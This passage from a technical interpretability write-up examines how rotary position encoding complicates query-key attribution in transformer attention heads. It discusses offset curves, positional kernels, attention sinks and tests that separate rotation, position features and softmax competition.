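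The pattern occurs in other heads too. Jonasson counted the frequencies with unusually large average keys in Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Between 92% and 97% of them were slow enough to be rotary offset features, compared with only about 30% of all frequencies. This is good evidence that real heads use large constant components to control attention by distance, though many of these components suppress distant tokens rather than select a particular offset. Cheng and colleagues found that the lowest frequencies contribute little to the peaks they studied. This is compatible with Jonasson's result because a slow component is nearly flat around a peak at a short offset.

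A rotary offset feature can mislead attribution at short range. The bias-bias term for the previous token would include −4.4 from this frequency, and the terms for the current token and the token two places back would include almost the same amount. The contribution therefore has almost no effect on the choice among these three tokens, even though −4.4 looks like strong evidence against attending to the previous token when that term is read alone. It matters only in comparison with distant tokens.

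The same component can also create an attention sink. In the Phi-1 head, the keys of the end-of-text token and the first newline point in nearly the same direction as the average query at this frequency. Only these two tokens, out of more than 800, get a positive contribution from the component, and they receive much of the head's attention. Here the key varies between tokens, so an attribution should pair the query's bias with a feature that marks the sink token.

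### Rotation in existing attribution methods

Kamath and colleagues assume in their QK attribution equations that the query and key matrices are the same at every position. In a footnote, they say they expect the basic approach to extend to rotary encoding, but they don't work out the extension or show an offset curve.

The Aunt Sally example from Kamath and colleagues shows why the curve would be useful. The text ends with a second "Aunt", after which Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". This shows that the features matter, but the text contains only one titled name, so the heads could identify it without using distance.

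Now suppose the text says "Uncle Bob and Aunt Sally", with one token per word. At "Sally", the relevant heads have to choose "Aunt", one token back, over "Uncle", four tokens back. The features for a first name and for a title could be equally active in both cases. In a rotary model, two explanations are possible:

- The curve for this feature pair is higher at offset 1 than at offset 4.
- The curve for this feature pair is nearly flat, and the bias-bias term adds a general preference for nearby tokens.

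Attribution at the actual offsets would show which term differs between "Aunt" and "Uncle". But if the difference comes from the feature pair, both tokens would have the same label, and only the curve would explain the difference. Kamath and colleagues don't say which position encoding Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, so it is unclear whether either explanation applies to that model.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present *HeadVis*, a tool that shows a head's attention over many texts and computes QK attributions for any chosen pair of tokens. One demonstration uses Gemma 3 1B, a rotary model, but they don't mention rotary encoding or explain how to include the rotation. The released version contains the interface and a specification for the server that computes attributions. Anyone who writes that server for a rotary model needs to include the rotation and should check that the terms add up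 to the score.

One of Luger and colleagues' examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how much a single attribution can leave out. The model splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and an early head attends from "776" back to "1". The attribution pairs a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1". The two tokens are always adjacent in this example, so the attribution can't show whether the head would also attend to a "1" ten tokens earlier. It also didn't show that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, which Luger and colleagues discovered by trying different years. Trying different offsets would be an equally simple test.

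Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present ACC++, a method for finding the parts of the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a token. It splits each head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions and measures what earlier components write along them. An earlier version needed a separate matrix for each offset in a rotary model. ACC++ instead applies the rotation to the token vectors, using matrices that depend on their positions, and then uses one fixed matrix for the whole head. They prove that this gives the exact score if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank, which they checked in the models they used.

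This solves the accounting problem but doesn't display the offset. In the one-frequency example, the rotated query and the rotated key of the previous token point in the same direction, at an angle of $m$ radians. If the two fixed directions are the axes of the plane, the score splits into

$$8 = 8\cos^2 m + 8\sin^2 m$$

The attribution gives the two directions 7.8 and 0.2 at position 3, and 0.6 and 7.4 at position 5. The head does the same thing at both positions, but a researcher looking at the individual directions would see two different explanations. Summing the attributions of the directions that belong to one frequency would remove this problem.

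Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe the signals they found. By their test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Rotation may contribute to the lower figures in Pythia and Gemma, because a signal along a fixed direction depends partly on the token's position. But the models also differ in size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether rotation contributes.

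### Reporting several offsets or a separate kernel

The simplest improvement is to report each feature pair's contribution at several offsets. A researcher can keep the recorded activations and replace $R_{n-m}$ with the matrix for another offset. The most informative offsets are those of the competing tokens, along with a few short and long distances. This adds little computation and shows exactly how the rotation affects the contribution. It doesn't predict the effect of moving the token in the text, because the features at both tokens might then change.

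Another option is to separate the part of the score that comes from the average query $\bar q$ and the average key $\bar k$. This part is a positional kernel for a rotary head, before the softmax. Writing $q'$ and $k'$ for what remains gives

$$q^\top R k = \bar q^\top R \bar k + q'^\top R \bar k + \bar q^\top R k' + q'^\top R k'$$

The first term is free of content and easy to plot. In the worked example, it is the entire score. In GPT-2, removing all the terms that contain position leaves a part that depends only on content, but with rotary encodings the other three terms still contain the rotation. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly argues that a clean positional factor is hard to isolate because content sets the height and phase of each wave. Averages can also hide unusual tokens. The two sink keys in Jonasson's Phi-1 head would hardly affect the average key, although they attract much of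 the attention.

The kernel works best for heads that attend to a fixed offset regardless of the text, while offset curves are more useful for heads that combine distance with meaning. For the latter, a researcher could report the kernel first and then the curves of the few feature pairs that differ most between the competing tokens.

### Finding query-key subspaces directly

A dictionary trained on the residual stream may not have the right units for explaining attention. Lee and colleagues therefore look for meaningful subspaces in the queries and keys themselves. They choose a property, such as an item's category, and collect queries along with keys that match the query on this property ($k^+$) and keys that don't ($k^-$). They then compute the contrastive covariance

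$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

If the two groups of keys are otherwise alike, their other properties cancel. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the query and key directions that represent the chosen property.

Lee and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. In one task, the prompt lists nine objects, each in a labelled box, and asks which box contains one of them. Heads that attend to the correct box use the object's identity, which usually takes up 9 or 10 dimensions, and the order in which the object and its box appeared, which takes up 2 or 3. When they swapped the components of two boxes' keys in either subspace, some of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping the components in both subspaces moved most of it, while doing the same in random subspaces of the same size had almost no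 effect.

The score then splits into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. This avoids the reconstruction errors of a dictionary because it doesn't use one. But researchers have to choose the properties in advance, so the method can't reveal a property that nobody thought to test.

Both models use rotary encoding, but the equations leave out the rotation, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether they took queries and keys before or after it. This matters most for order, because boxes that appear earlier are also further from the question. After rotation, keys for the first and ninth boxes would differ even if their content were identical, so distance could explain some of the separation between them. Distance can't easily explain why queries about the third object match the third box, since every query comes from the end of the prompt. The query must contain some information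 about order. Adding varying amounts of filler between the boxes would separate the effects of distance and order, because it would change the distances but not the order.

The method can also produce an offset curve if the queries and keys come from before the rotation. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives the expected score at each frequency from the covariance between queries and keys. For a query $(q_1, q_2)$ and key $(k_1, k_2)$ in the two dimensions that rotate together, the expected score before division by $\sqrt{d}$ is

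$$\mathbb{E}[q_1k_1 + q_2k_2]\cos(\theta\Delta) + \mathbb{E}[q_1k_2 - q_2k_1]\sin(\theta\Delta)$$

In the worked example, the coefficients after division by $\sqrt{d}$ are 4.3 for the cosine and 6.7 for the sine. The cosine alone would put the peak at the current token, and the sine moves it to the previous one. Applying this formula to $\Delta C$ would show the distances at which a match in category or order raises the score, assuming the match itself doesn't depend on distance.

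A more general approach is to learn query and key features together. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe early experiments in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature, and the products add up to the attention scores. They struggled to reproduce attention patterns accurately with a small number of active features, and what they did reproduce came almost entirely from about 1,000 induction features. Offsets may be part of the difficulty, because a single feature pair contributes $f(m)\,g(n)$, which can't both depend only on $m-n$ and peak at the previous token. Even the one-frequency example needs a sum of two such products, as does the ideal circle of position vectors in GPT-2.

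Jermyn and colleagues suspect the design is too restrictive and have moved on to features with more dimensions. They don't discuss position encodings, but such features could express an offset more easily.

### Separating three causes of positional attention

A head's attention can depend on position because of the rotation, because of position features in the residual stream, or because the softmax covers more tokens at later positions. Each cause needs a different explanation, and a researcher can test for each.

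We can test for rotation by changing the position numbers that one head uses for its queries while leaving the tokens and the residual stream unchanged. In the worked example, adding 1 to every query's position number changes the score to $8\cos\Delta$, so the head attends most to the current token instead of the previous one. If a head found the previous token only by matching position features in the stream, this change would not redirect it in the same way. *LLM Biases* also isolates the effect of rotation by comparing two identical keys at different distances from the same query.

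The test for position features instead keeps the offset fixed and changes the absolute position. A researcher can place the same passage after different amounts of unrelated text and compare the scores before the softmax. Both tokens move by the same amount, so the rotation between them does not change, and any change in the score must come from the residual stream. The added text could affect the stream through its content, so the test needs many different prefixes. The regression that Ruscio and colleagues use for absolute-position leakage is a statistical version of this test, because it first fits a separate average score for each offset.

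A change in the score shows that the stream is involved, but not that a position feature is responsible. To check, a researcher can reset the suspected features at both tokens to their values from the original placement and recompute the score. If most of the change disappears, these features explain it. Otherwise, the cause may be other features or the reconstruction error. For boundary-relative position, the researcher would move a newline or full stop instead, as with the heads that compare a line's character count with its width.

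Competition in the softmax affects attention weights without changing a single score. The one-frequency head gives the previous token a score of 8 at every position, but its share of attention falls as the causal mask lets in more tokens:

| Position of the attending token | Score of the previous token | Attention to the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 98% |
| 3 | 8 | 95% |
| 7 | 8 | 56% |
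| 99 | 8 | 7% |

QK attribution for the previous token would be identical in all four rows. We can test for competition by keeping every score fixed and recomputing the softmax without some of the tokens. At position 7, leaving out the token seven places back raises the previous token's share of attention from 56% to 95%, so the omitted token is the main competitor.

Luger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect effects that depend on competition between tokens, because it examines one query and one key at a time. ACC++ handles competition better because it removes signals until the attention weight drops below a threshold, recomputing the whole softmax each time. It therefore counts a signal as important only if it favours the chosen token over its competitors.

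Competition for attention in one layer can also create a position feature for the next. For example, a first-layer head may give BOS a smaller share of its attention as the text grows. The test on a later head would then find a position feature, and tracing that feature's origin would require running the softmax test on the earlier head that wrote it.
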